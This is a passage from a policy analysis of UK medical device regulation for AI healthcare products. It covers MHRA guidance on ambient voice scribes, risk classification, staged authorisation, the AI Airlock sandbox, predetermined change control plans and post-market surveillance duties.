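Bicknell read the MHRA's June report as suggesting that the framework did not need a "complete overhaul", only adaptation to deal better with the risks of AI. That reading fits the answers of respondents as a whole. The figures HTN reported appear to contradict it because they cover only patients and the public, slightly more of whom chose an overhaul than significant reform.

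"Adaptation" fits the government's plans, since the MHRA is amending the 2002 Regulations instead of replacing them, but the word may be too mild. Most respondents wanted at least substantial change, and the Commission's proposals cover the definition of a device, the risk classes, updates and penalties, which make up much of what a manufacturer deals with. A company selling a Class IIa program might experience the result as an adjustment, but one whose only product moved from self-declared Class I to Class IIa would have to obtain a certificate from an approved body.

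### How far the firms' interests colour their advice

Law firms earn money by advising on regulatory change, so they have a reason to present it as large and urgent. Bicknell's article refers to "early mover advantage" and ends by inviting readers to contact the firm and attend a networking event. Following the recommendation to start preparing before the rules exist also means buying advice sooner.

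Even so, the firms were fairly cautious. Bicknell acknowledged that the final framework was still being developed and played down the need for an overhaul, which does not benefit a firm that sells advice on overhauls. Mills & Reeve pointed to the difficulty of the task and did not promise an early result.

Companies can sensibly use such advice by separating work that has value under the present law from work that only a future rule would justify. A manufacturer needs good surveillance anyway, and a hospital may require performance figures before buying. If a product is correctly in Class I, paying for a Class IIa assessment in case a 2027 consultation recommends it would be much riskier, unless the company already wants the certificate for another reason, such as selling in a market that requires one.

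Other firms also wrote before the Commission made its recommendations. In *What future UK regulation of AI in healthcare looks like now*, Rory Trust of the law firm Burges Salmon covered four regulatory initiatives from the first half of June. Trust thought they gave health technology companies and the NHS valuable insight into future requirements for developing, deploying and monitoring AI, but noted that the recommendations themselves were still to come. A small developer would have had trouble keeping up with four initiatives in two weeks, let alone working out which ones changed its obligations, which helps explain the demand for this kind of article.

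In *AI in healthcare*, written for Browne Jacobson's medical malpractice newsletter, O'Reilly (2026) said that reform was coming and considered what it would mean for healthcare providers and insurers. The same issue covered the risks of remote consultations and the use of American malpractice data to anticipate British claims. Insurers are less able than manufacturers to wait for the roadmap, because they have to set premiums for the coming year whatever stage the reforms have reached. They therefore need a view on AI before the government has settled who is responsible for what.

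### What industry asked for and what the government accepted

The technology trade association techUK responded to the MHRA's call for evidence with input from companies across the sector. Its recommendations covered risk-based regulation, classification, liability, post-market surveillance and clearer coordination between regulators and the NHS (techUK, 2026). All five subjects appear in some form in what the government accepted in October.

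| What techUK raised in February | What the government accepted or announced in October | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based regulation | Regulation proportionate to risk, throughout a product's life | What each level of risk will require |
| Classification | A consultation in 2027 | The new classes and when they would apply |
| Liability | Shared responsibility, and work with partners on redress | Whether the law on liability will change |
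| Post-market surveillance | More regular performance reports, and an AI Airlock phase on monitoring | What manufacturers must report, and how often |
| Coordination | A roadmap with responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | Whether the NHS in all four nations will follow the same approach |

This is only a partial success for industry, as the last column shows. The government has agreed to work on the subjects techUK raised, but it has not agreed with techUK's answers.

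techUK was itself careful about this in June. It said that industry's priorities were "well represented" in the Commission's evidence and that the direction of travel was unmistakable, but it also told members that the findings described the evidence and were not yet recommendations. It planned to stay involved and to ask members for their views on the final report. The evidence represented patients' priorities as well, and most patients and members of the public thought the framework too loose, so the association still had plenty to argue about.

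Individual suppliers welcomed the recommendations in September. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Ciaron Hoye, health strategy director at the software company OneAdvanced, who said the emphasis on continuous monitoring and human oversight was particularly important. Another reaction in the same article was that responsible AI requires a clinician to review every note before it enters the record. That standard would change little for suppliers of note-taking software, because review by a clinician is already part of what keeps a simple transcription tool outside device law. Support from a company that expected to lose its Class I status would be stronger evidence that industry accepts the reforms.

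The MHRA has also been promoting the reforms to device manufacturers abroad. Paulsen was due to speak on 20 October at the conference of AdvaMed, the American medical technology trade association. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* said the agency was offering manufacturers more flexible lifecycle regulation, sandboxes and closer work with other regulators. The 2030 Strategy also includes wider use of approvals from trusted foreign regulators, among them the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For an American manufacturer, this may matter more than any of the AI-specific changes, because it could avoid having two regulators assess the same product.

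Recognition of foreign approvals does not fully fit the Commission's argument that a check before sale reveals too little about how an AI system will perform later and in other settings. An FDA decision based on American patients and equipment would have the same limitation in a British hospital, so the more the MHRA relies on other countries' approvals, the more it will need good monitoring in the UK. Companies with a recognised foreign approval would therefore probably still face some British regulation.

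Paulsen said that the UK was "moving from policy into practice", and cited the AI Airlock sandbox. That fairly describes the sandbox and the MHRA's new partnerships with NHS London and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, but not yet the rules for companies outside those schemes.

### Doubts about enforcement and funding

Few of these commentators opposed the Commission's general approach, and the more serious doubts are about whether anyone will carry it out properly. In *Sharp focus*, published in the pharmaceutical trade magazine PharmaTimes on 13 November, Dr Hugh Harvey (2026) observed that the UK, the EU and the US had all spent the year moving oversight of medical AI out of the approval process and into real-world use. He thought this could benefit both patients and pharmaceutical companies moving into AI, but only if the monitoring was "properly enforced and funded".

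Harvey warned that a model may do worse at a new hospital than it did in testing, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months. If regulators ask for less evidence before approval because they expect monitoring to catch such problems, but the monitoring is poor, patients are worse off than under the old system, because a strict approval process at least screens the product before anyone is exposed to it.

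Britain has not yet made that exchange, and the UK does not offer pharmaceutical companies the conditional authorisation that Harvey expects them to encounter. But the warning applies to the order of the government's reforms. There is a date for the draft guidance that should make updates easier but none for stronger enforcement powers, and there is little sign of new money for monitoring outside the AI Airlock.

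The MHRA could answer much of this criticism by bringing in performance reports, and the staff to read them, before it relaxes any check on new products. Companies would then face the added work before the savings, though many asked for the reverse.

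## Classifying an AI product and bringing it to market

A developer with a new healthcare product has to work out whether it is a medical device, then which risk class it belongs to and how it can lawfully reach patients. The government has accepted recommendations on all three decisions, but a company launching in early 2027 will still have to make them under the present rules.

### Whether the product is a medical device

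Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Under the 2002 Regulations, the intended purpose of most devices comes from the labelling, instructions for use and promotional material. A sales presentation therefore counts as evidence of intended purpose, even if the company's regulatory staff never saw it.

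Neither the technology nor the setting determines whether software is a medical device. A simple risk calculator can fall under device law even when a program built on a large language model does not. Software that displays a medical textbook is not a device, even if a doctor uses the book to reach a diagnosis, because the software only reproduces the text.

That last example comes from the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July that applies the test to nine hypothetical products. According to techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the MHRA developed the guidance jointly with NHS England. The trade association welcomed its clarity.

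Suppose a company sells a program that listens to GP consultations. A patient describes a three-week cough and some weight loss, and the program produces a transcript and a summary, which the GP corrects before saving. The program is not a medical device, because it only documents the conversation. It could also sort the information into lists of problems and medicines, remind the GP of missing entries, or draft a letter using details from the patient's record without becoming one. This holds only if the GP reviews the results and the company does not intend the program to derive or recommend anything new that affects clinical decisions.

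A program that suggests clinical codes, the standard labels that record systems use for conditions and treatments, can easily fall outside the MHRA's example. If the GP says "asthma", the program may offer the code for asthma. But if the GP mentions only wheezing and an inhaler and the program deduces the diagnosis, the example no longer covers it.

The product would become a device if the company added an "insights" button that listed lung cancer as a possible diagnosis or proposed a follow-up test. It would still be a device if the button were optional and an on-screen warning said that insights do not replace normal diagnosis, as in one of the MHRA's examples. The MHRA also considers a program a device if it saves its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's confirmation.

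All the products that the MHRA places outside device law leave the final check to a clinician, but that check is not enough by itself to exclude a product. In another example, a program suggests diagnoses for the clinician to review but shows little or none of its reasoning. The MHRA counts it as a device because the manufacturer expects the clinician to rely on the program's output instead of their own knowledge.

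Generative AI complicates the test because a model can produce text that nobody asked for. If a summarising program occasionally invents a diagnosis, the MHRA does not automatically treat diagnosis as part of the program's intended purpose. But it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from how they present the product. A company that knew its program often added diagnoses and did not fix it would have trouble calling them unintended.

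Doctors objected to the guidance soon after it appeared. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians warned that regulators might treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them, regardless of what the products do in practice. One of the MHRA's own examples supports this concern. It describes a scribe that functions identically to a product outside device law but counts as a device solely because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the ruling leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

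The doctors are right that a summary can harm a patient without containing a diagnosis. If it leaves out a drug allergy, the next doctor to read the record may prescribe the drug. But device status would not have given the doctors the independent check they want. A basic scribe would probably be in Class I, so its manufacturer would have to register it, monitor it and report serious incidents, but no outside body would test the summaries. Deciding device status by function would also be awkward, because the same transcription engine can serve a clinic and a solicitor's office.

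NHS purchasing rules have added to the confusion. When NHS England set out to create a registry of ambient voice suppliers in October 2025, it required them to hold "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*, a page on an NHS advice site. The phrase is misleading because nobody accredits most Class I manufacturers. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, written by the law firm Bird & Bird after the July guidance, still advised suppliers that they would generally need to register their products as medical devices to be listed.

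The maker of a plain transcription tool could therefore find that a buyer wants a status for which, on the MHRA's reading, the product does not qualify. It would do better to show NHS England the guidance and ask which requirement applies than to add a medical claim to obtain the status. Such a claim would make the product subject to the whole of device law and might put it in a class that needs outside certification.

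### Which risk class it belongs to

Manufacturers classify their own devices under rules that Britain took from a 1993 European directive. Software counts as an "active" device, a category designed for powered equipment, and the wording is dated. Rule 10, which deals with diagnostic devices, covers equipment that puts energy into the body and equipment that tracks radioactive drugs, but has no provision for algorithms.

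For most software, the relevant part of Rule 10 puts a device in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" or monitors vital physiological processes. A device that monitors vital signs moves up to Class IIb if a change in those signs, such as a failure of breathing, could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts every active device that no other rule covers in Class I.

Much therefore depends on what "direct diagnosis" means. The MHRA interprets software as allowing direct diagnosis if it gives a diagnosis, supplies decisive information for one, or is sold with a claim that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. Even an indicative diagnosis may be enough if members of the public use the product themselves. The agency would put a program in Class IIa if it estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation and clinicians are meant to rely on that figure when choosing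 treatment.

The table applies these criteria to the ambient voice products. The MHRA gives a class only for the probability estimate, so the other entries in the last column are interpretations of its criteria.

| What the product does | Medical device? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises for a clinician's review | No | None |
| Offers codes for conditions that the clinician named aloud | No | None |
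| Only summarises, but its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes | Possibly IIa, because of the claim |
| Suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review | Yes | Probably IIa |
| Estimates the probability of a disease, as a basis for treatment | Yes | IIa |
| Decides on follow-up tests and orders them itself | Yes | Probably IIa, if the decision rests on a diagnosis |

Rule 12 helps to explain why so much AI is in Class I. For example, one program might prioritise patients on a consultant's waiting list, and another might propose a dose for a condition the doctor has already diagnosed. Neither obviously makes a diagnosis, so their manufacturers may be able to argue for Class I by default, although a mistake by either could do serious harm.

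The Commission thought the risks of many self-declared products were too little understood. These products may be in Class I because manufacturers applied outdated rules correctly, or because they interpreted the rules in their own favour and nobody checked. The MHRA needs new regulations to move a product that is correctly in Class I, but it can challenge a wrong classification under existing law without waiting for the 2027 consultation.

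The government has accepted that it needs a clearer definition and a better classification system. One model for the new classes is the EU system already used in Northern Ireland, which puts software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Britain could copy this system, which would suit companies that sell in both markets, or devise one that leaves more low-risk software in Class I. The government has not said which it prefers.

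Companies can still make a reasonable guess about which products are most likely to move to a higher class. A symptom checker for the public is a likely candidate, since its users lack the training to question its answers. So are any tools now in Class I that rank patients by urgency, predict deterioration or recommend treatment. A program that helps patients keep a symptom diary is less likely to move up if the system is proportionate.

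### Clinical evidence and the cost of a higher class

To get the certificate required for Class IIa, a manufacturer would submit its technical documentation to an approved body, which would also audit its quality management system (the procedures it uses to design, test and correct its products). The manufacturer would also pay for later audits to keep the certificate. The MHRA's guidance gives no estimate of the price or time, and both would depend heavily on how much of this work the company had already done.

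A Class I manufacturer is already supposed to have most of the evidence that a higher class requires. It must hold technical documentation and a clinical evaluation, which assesses the data showing that the device is safe and performs as intended. A careful company might find that moving to a higher class mainly meant paying fees and waiting for an assessor. A company that had treated self-declaration as a formality would have to gather the evidence for the first time, possibly while hundreds of surgeries were already using its product.

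The intended purpose also determines what the evidence has to show. For example, one program might mark shadows on chest scans for a radiologist who will examine every scan anyway. Its maker has to show that radiologists find more cancers with its help and do not start to overlook what it leaves unmarked. Another program might tell the hospital which chest scans no radiologist needs to see. Its maker has to show that it almost never misses a cancer, because nobody will catch the error. The second claim needs a far larger study, even if both products use the same underlying model.

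A high accuracy score from the developer's own test data is weak support for either claim. The test images need to come from patients whose scans were not used in training, and preferably from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The test also needs enough patients of different ages, ethnic groups and states of health to reveal poor results in any one group. Even then, it measures only the program's performance, and a clinician who is tired or in a hurry may use the program differently from the people in a study.

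Most respondents to the call for evidence thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, but reform may allow some products to reach patients with less clinical evidence. Rory Trust of Burges Salmon wrote in June that observers widely expected regulation to shift from an initial "high-jump" towards monitoring and incident reporting. The Commission's main proposal for new products, staged authorisation, would partly make that shift.

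### How staged authorisation would work

Under current law, a manufacturer generally has to run a clinical investigation to use an uncertified Class IIa product on patients. This is a formal study that the manufacturer must notify the MHRA about beforehand. To sell the product for ordinary care, it needs the certificate. Staged authorisation would create an intermediate stage in which the product is in real use, but only in certain places and under supervision.

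Britain has tried a version of this for devices in general. The MHRA (2025) described a pilot, the Innovative Devices Access Pathway, that included an "Unmet Clinical Need Authorisation". This allowed the agency to give patients controlled access to a new technology that met a need existing products did not. In August 2025 the MHRA and its partners were still evaluating the pilot. The pilot is a useful precedent, but requiring an unmet need would exclude many AI products. For example, a program that reads scans slightly better than its rivals would not qualify, although patients might benefit from it.

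The first step in the Commission's scheme would be choosing hospitals. HTN reports that suitable routes could include partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate sufficient "AI readiness". In March 2026, the Commission's members discussed a proposal to accredit such providers in tiers and give them earlier access to AI. The minutes published by the MHRA describe readiness as having the systems, digital infrastructure, governance and skills to deploy AI safely. They also record that members thought "AI readiness" and "novel" AI still needed defining. The chair described the proposals as a way to stimulate discussion, and the MHRA was not developing them at that point.

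The product would then go into use under what *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* calls "close supervision and tight guardrails". A manufacturer can't tell from either phrase what to do. For a program that reads chest scans, the controls might limit its use to adults at two named hospitals and require a radiologist to read every scan before seeing the program's answer. A stricter version would at first withhold the answers from the clinical team, so that an error could not affect anyone's care, and later compare the answers with the final diagnoses.

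While the product is in use, the manufacturer would gather real-world evidence to support full authorisation. This could be slow even with a willing hospital. Suppose the program looks for a cancer that one in every 100 scanned patients has. About 100 of the first 10,000 patients scanned would have it. If the program found 90 of those cancers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A regulator could not tell from those figures whether the program was better than a radiologist who finds 88%, and would know even less about its performance in any one ethnic group. Adding hospitals would produce evidence faster, but it would also expose more patients to the program before the regulator knew how well it worked.

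At the end of the trial stage, the regulator would have to widen the authorisation, extend the trial or withdraw the product. The Commission's announcement says only that a model would demonstrate safety and performance "before being granted fuller authorisation". A workable scheme would set the required standard before the product is used on any patient, preferably as a comparison with existing care, and would specify which results would stop the trial. Otherwise a company that had spent two years in the scheme and a hospital that had got used to the product would both have reasons to interpret disappointing results favourably.

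The Commission's comparison with L-plates conveys the general idea well. A learner drives under supervision and proves their competence on real roads rather than in a classroom. But a learner also has a provisional licence with printed conditions, a supervisor who must meet legal requirements, and a test with a published standard. Staged authorisation has none of these yet. The comparison also overstates how well the technology transfers between places. Someone who passes the test in Leeds can be expected to drive in Cardiff, but a program may perform worse in Cardiff than it did in Leeds. Because the manufacturer may also change the program after it passes, a staged route would need to fit with change control plans.

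The government has committed itself only to exploring the idea, so most of the scheme is still open:

| Part of the scheme | What the Commission's published outline provides | What nobody has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Products | New AI models | What counts as new, and how much evidence a product needs to enter |
| First users | Healthcare providers that can show AI readiness | The standard for readiness, and who checks it |
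| Controls | Close supervision and additional risk controls | Limits on sites and patients, and whether a clinician must check every output |
| Evidence | Real-world safety and performance | Measures, numbers of patients and length of the stage |
| Patients | A general expectation that they know when AI is in use | Whether a patient can refuse a product at the trial stage |
| Outcome | Fuller authorisation for products that prove themselves | The pass mark, the grounds for withdrawal and any right of appeal |
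| Legal basis | A recommendation to the MHRA | The regulations, and any fee |

#### Risks for the first patients

Critics can fairly object that the first patients would carry a risk on behalf of everyone who came later. Supervision reduces this risk, but probably by less than one might expect. In the AI Airlock sandbox, companies and officials studied how human checks change over time. *Trust* reports that people may assess an AI system's output differently once it has proved consistently reliable, which makes their oversight less effective as a safety control. A radiologist who has agreed with a program 500 times in a row may look less carefully at the next scan, so a good program could weaken the supervision on which its early use depends.

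Refusing all early use also denies some patients the benefit of a better product while it waits for a certificate. The case for a staged route is strongest where current care is poor and a wrong answer is easy to notice and correct. It is much weaker for a program that decides who does not need a scan, because an error may go unnoticed until the patient returns with advanced disease.

Patients in a formal study have protections that ordinary treatment does not provide in the same form, such as ethics committee review and usually a request for consent. Staged use would have features of both. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, says in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that it told the Commission there needed to be more clarity about when AI-related activities count as research. A manufacturer would need to know this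 before designing its first stage. If a research ethics committee had to approve the work, the "fast" route might take as long to start as a clinical investigation.

At the March meeting, members of the Commission said that early access should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their systems are safe, perform well and improve patients' outcomes. They also wanted enhanced surveillance of early-stage systems and a quick way to resolve disputes, so that long court cases did not interrupt access. These conditions are sensible, but the one on outcomes would be hard for a product to meet when it enters the market, because new products usually lack evidence that patients live longer or recover better.

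#### Companies without a partner hospital

A route to market that depends on AI-ready hospitals favours companies that already have contacts at one. A large supplier can approach the trusts that use its scanners or record systems, while a small start-up may have a better program but no contacts in any hospital's IT department. Many other companies will also be approaching the hospitals most likely to qualify.

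The MHRA could ease this by matching companies with hospitals, which its London sandbox already does on a small scale. Trust notes that the scheme, known as London Region I, will take up to ten manufacturers, which is too few for all the firms that might want a place. At the March meeting, Commission members also wanted incentives to help providers move up the tiers of readiness. If funded, these would increase the supply of partners over time.

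Using only the best-prepared hospitals would also weaken the evidence. Their equipment is likely to be newer and their staff more used to AI, so the results may not hold in a small district hospital. Requiring evidence from at least one ordinary hospital before full authorisation would address this, but such a hospital might fail the readiness test. The MHRA will have to decide how much risk to accept to learn how a product performs in the hospitals where most patients would encounter it.

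### What the AI Airlock has found so far

The AI Airlock is the closest thing companies have to a forum for working through these problems with the regulator. It began as a pilot in 2024, and a second phase followed. Taking part does not authorise a product, which must still meet the 2002 Regulations before it can go on sale. Companies gain early contact with the people who will interpret those regulations and some influence on the guidance they write.

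Phase 2 covered the purpose of AI systems, updates to them, and AI-powered in vitro diagnostics, which analyse samples such as blood or tissue. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop the agency held on the first of these topics with TORTUS, whose ambient voice product uses a large language model, and Numan, an online healthcare company that took part as a simulation. Patient representatives, academics, AI specialists and NHS England also attended. Participants examined how added functions, links to other systems and real-world use can change a product's scope and class. They also tested controls on performance drift and on use outside the stated purpose (off-label use).

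TORTUS had self-declared its product as a Class I medical device. This made it a good test case for the boundary the MHRA drew in July, because a scribe can be outside device law, in Class I or in Class IIa, depending on its functions and what its maker says about it. A supplier may cross both boundaries within a year by adding features to an existing product.

The programme report came out in June. According to Trust, it concluded that the purpose of a generative AI product can change during its life and that guidance on this was vital. The ambient voice guidance followed within weeks, but it covers only one type of product, so a company whose chatbot advises patients on their medicines still has to reason from examples about scribes.

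The report also recommended guidance on measuring performance, especially for in vitro diagnostics. A measure should be clinically meaningful, so that a change in it matters to patients, and the change should be statistically detectable. It can be hard to meet both requirements. Deaths from missed cancers matter greatly, but there may be too few in any one hospital to show a trend. The number of scans a program flags each day is easy to track, but it is a poor guide to whether patients are better off. A developer preparing for staged authorisation would need at least one measure that meets both requirements.

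Another finding was that AI products need robust governance whatever their regulatory status. This supports part of the Royal College's complaint, because the safety of a scribe that device law does not cover depends on arrangements that the MHRA does not enforce. NHS England has published its own guidance on using scribes. It also sent a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), to the chief executives and information officers of NHS trusts on the day the MHRA's guidance appeared.

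The Airlock's findings come from small groups of volunteers working closely with officials, so they are more useful for identifying problems than for showing how common those problems are. Companies that apply to a sandbox are also unlikely to interpret the Class I rules loosely and hope to avoid scrutiny.

Phase 3 opened on 6 October 2026, and the MHRA planned to choose a "first wave" of companies in November, so there should be later opportunities to join. This phase focuses on monitoring, so it is less useful than the previous one to a developer still deciding on a class. It may be more useful for staged authorisation, because the same methods could show whether a product in its first hospitals should be used more widely.

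### Mistakes a developer can make now

The easiest mistake is to let marketing contradict the product's intended purpose. For example, a regulatory manager may write that an AI scribe "summarises consultations for review", and a few months later a salesperson tells a hospital that it "catches what doctors miss". The sales claim is also evidence of the product's intended purpose. Companies can avoid this problem by having one person approve every public claim, including those in slides, online advertisements and tender responses. Bird & Bird advised suppliers that had not formally analysed their product's intended purpose to do so as an immediate priority. The advice is sound, even though law firms have an interest in the work.

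The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. It also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk and expects manufacturers to try safer design first. If a scribe is not meant to suggest diagnoses, the developer should build it not to, test that it doesn't, and keep the test results.

The MHRA wants manufacturers to consider whether device law applies each time they change a product, and a change to a product built on a general-purpose language model can take just an afternoon. A developer might add a question box meant for finding dates and test results in a patient's record, then find that doctors ask it for a diagnosis. The release checklist should therefore include the question of whether device law applies, and somebody should have the authority to hold a feature back until the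 company has answered it.

A subtler mistake is to collect evidence for a narrower product than the one on sale. A company may test its program as an aid to specialists, then sell it to GPs, who see fewer serious cases and have less experience of the disease. Even an excellent study with specialists would not show that the program works for GPs. An approved body would probably notice the mismatch, but a Class I product might get no outside check until a patient has been harmed.

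## Updating and monitoring a product after launch

British law deals with updates to an AI-enabled medical device mainly through reassessment, and with performance drift mainly through post-market surveillance.

### What a manufacturer must do when it changes a model

The manufacturer first decides whether a change is minor or significant. The NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*, a guide for developers, gives removing bugs as an example of a minor change. A change is significant if it alters the product's use, or if the software starts making a decision that used to need a user's input. For more detail, the guide refers developers to 2014 European guidance on design changes.

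If an approved body certified the device, the manufacturer has to tell that body about a significant change and may have to wait while it reviews the new version. A Class I manufacturer reassesses the product itself, updates its technical documentation and releases the new version. A company that retrains a Class I program every month can therefore release each version without waiting for an outside review, but nobody outside the company checks whether later versions are as good as the first.

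Minor and significant changes are hard to tell apart in AI products. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) explains that some models stay fixed after launch, while others are retrained in batches or continuously, and that even small changes to the data or the model can raise safety concerns. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop to test a draft flowchart for identifying significant changes, based on whether a change affected the intended purpose, what had changed in the product or model, and what the impact would be.

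The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the views of delegates from industry, clinical practice, regulation and academia, not MHRA policy. The delegates thought the technical size of a change was a poor guide to its significance. For example, moving a decimal point on a screen takes very little code but could cause a clinician to misread a result.

Updates to products built on large language models are even harder to assess. The manufacturer can change the underlying general-purpose model (the foundation model), its instructions, the information it draws on or its settings, and a change to one may alter the effect of the others. The foundation model may also change in ways the device manufacturer cannot fully see. Because such a product can give different answers to the same question, the manufacturer cannot simply rerun its old tests and look for differences.

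### How a change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) settles most of these questions in advance. The MHRA's minutes of the Commission's March 2026 meeting describe the PCCP as a manufacturer's proposal that specifies the planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and control them, and how it will assess their effects.

**Permitted changes.** For example, the plan for a program that marks suspicious shadows on chest scans might let the manufacturer retrain it up to four times a year on new scans of adults, taken with the types of scanner the program already supports. The table shows the limits that delegates at the MHRA's workshop thought such plans should have.

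| Proposed change | Delegates' view |
|---|---|
| Refining a language model's instructions | Probably suitable for a plan, within agreed performance limits |
| Adding training data from a population the product already covers | Possibly not significant, depending on how the manufacturer validates it |
| Retraining to correct poor results in one group of patients | Suitable in principle, within agreed performance limits |
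| Switching to another version of the foundation model | Outside a plan in most cases |
| Reducing human checks | More likely to be significant, but no agreed rule |
| Extending a product from adults to children | Probably needs reassessment |
| Offering a professional's tool to the public | Widely seen as significant |
| Any change that raises the risk class | Outside a plan |

The entry on foundation models could cause the most trouble. Developers often replace these models and withdraw old versions, which may force a device manufacturer to switch. If plans cannot cover the switch, they will be least useful for some of the products that change fastest.

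**Test protocol.** The plan specifies the data and measures that the manufacturer will use to test each update. For the chest-scan program, the data could be a fixed set of scans that the manufacturer never uses for training. The set becomes less representative as hospitals buy new scanners, but if the manufacturer replaces it, new results are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. The manufacturer could test the old and new versions of the program on both sets before retiring the older set.

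For a tool that summarises patient records, delegates suggested measuring invented facts, omissions of clinically relevant information and misplaced emphasis. They thought using a second AI system to grade the summaries would be practical, but warned that it might have the same weaknesses as the first.

The manufacturer may release an update only if it meets acceptance thresholds set beforehand. For example, the new version might have to find at least 90% of cancers overall and at least 87% in each main group of patients. The manufacturer should compare each update with the version originally assessed as well as the latest one. If the rule only limited each update to a loss of one percentage point from the previous version, four updates in a year could take the program from 90% to 86% without any of them breaking it. The delegates strongly agreed that manufacturers need to track this kind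 of cumulative change.

**Rollback.** The plan states when the manufacturer will withdraw an update and what will replace it, such as the previous version or a process without AI. Delegates doubted that going back to working without AI would always be realistic. A hospital that has reorganised its radiologists' work around a program may not have enough radiologists to read every scan unaided at short notice. A manufacturer that rolls back an update for safety reasons should also treat the problem as a surveillance matter.

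**Notice to users.** The delegates wanted guidance on which changes manufacturers must actively tell users about, especially changes that affect results, thresholds, interpretation or workflow. For example, a radiologist who has learned that a program rarely marks very small shadows needs to know if a new version marks many of them. A list of fixed bugs can go in the release notes.

A plan can also help a manufacturer correct a known weakness. DeepX AI, one of the companies at the workshop, makes a tool that helps pharmacies triage possibly cancerous skin lesions. UK datasets contain too few images of darker skin, and making a model reliable across all groups could take about ten times as much data as the UK has. DeepX said it could use a plan to agree in advance how it would correct the weakness as more data became available. It is still unclear whether regulators would accept foreign or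 synthetic (artificially generated) images, and delegates warned that synthetic images could amplify bias. The alternative may be to exclude some patients from the product's intended purpose, which would be bad for health equity.

### The legal status of change control plans

The MHRA supports predetermined change control plans, but the 2002 Regulations do not yet provide for them. The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* sets out five principles that it agreed with the FDA and Health Canada. Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidelines for machine-learning-enabled medical devices* explains the first two, that a plan must be limited to specific changes and that risk must guide its design and use. The other three call for evidence, transparency and attention to the product's whole life. A manufacturer can use the principles to write a good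 plan, but following them does not entitle the manufacturer to skip a reassessment.

The legal change would come from the draft amendment to the 2002 Regulations, which the MHRA published on 8 May 2026, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Manufacturers could avoid reassessment only if their changes stay within an approved plan and are supported by good quality management, risk management and post-market data, according to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. A company with weak post-market surveillance would therefore have trouble using the new route.

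Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that the draft also includes explicit cybersecurity obligations. These could conflict with slow reassessment, because a manufacturer may need to fix a security flaw within days. The workshop delegates wanted the MHRA to clarify when a security fix counts as a significant change rather than routine maintenance.

The MHRA's draft guidance on updates, due by December 2026, could settle questions that the draft amendment's general conditions leave open, such as how much change is too much and when manufacturers must notify users. It could also clarify whether a fall in accuracy may trigger a planned update without a new submission to the regulator.

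Until the amendment is in force, a manufacturer can write a plan and discuss it with its approved body, but still has to follow the current rules on significant changes. A British plan would be of little use for a product that relies on a CE mark, because to keep the mark, the manufacturer would still have to meet the EU's requirements for changes.

### Surveillance duties since June 2025

The current surveillance rules took effect on 16 June 2025, through an amendment to the 2002 Regulations. They apply to devices in every risk class, including CE-marked devices sold in Great Britain. The MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* sets out a phased reform in which these rules come before the pre-market changes, with further legislation to follow.

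Each manufacturer must have a surveillance plan for collecting and assessing information about its device throughout the device's life, and must follow it. If the manufacturer finds a problem, it must decide whether the balance of benefit and risk has changed and take any corrective action needed. If it withdraws a faulty version for safety reasons, it must also inform the MHRA and users.

Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, normally within 15 days of learning of them, down from 30 under the earlier guidance. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report a significant increase in less serious incidents.

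Periodic safety reporting depends on a device's risk class. Manufacturers of Class IIa devices must update their safety reports at least every two years, and manufacturers of Class IIb and III devices must do so every year. Manufacturers of Class I devices prepare a simpler report and give it to the MHRA on request. The MHRA may therefore receive no routine figures on the accuracy of a self-declared AI product.

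Incident reports are also a poor way to find a gradual decline in performance. A program that finds 90% of cancers misses one in ten even when it works as expected. If it starts to miss more, no individual miss shows that the rate has risen. To detect the decline, somebody has to count the misses and compare them with the total number of cancers.

### What the accepted recommendations would add

HTN's list of recommendations includes more regular performance reports and a process for reporting declining accuracy. Neither is a legal duty yet, but both would help with gradual decline, because a manufacturer could report a worrying trend before linking it to a particular patient's injury.

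"More regular" does not specify a frequency. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) summarised the September recommendations as calling for "continuous monitoring", but a manufacturer could check its product every day and still report to the MHRA only once a year. In March, commissioners asked what performance data regulators would see through change control plans, and agreed that those plans needed to include surveillance.

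The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also wanted better reporting and information sharing. A manufacturer cannot calculate its program's accuracy unless hospitals share their confirmed diagnoses. The *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* show that commissioners had discussed access to patient and safety data in December 2025. They had also discussed oversight of AI products sold directly to consumers, whose manufacturers may have no hospital to supply confirmed diagnoses.

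#### The Yellow Card scheme

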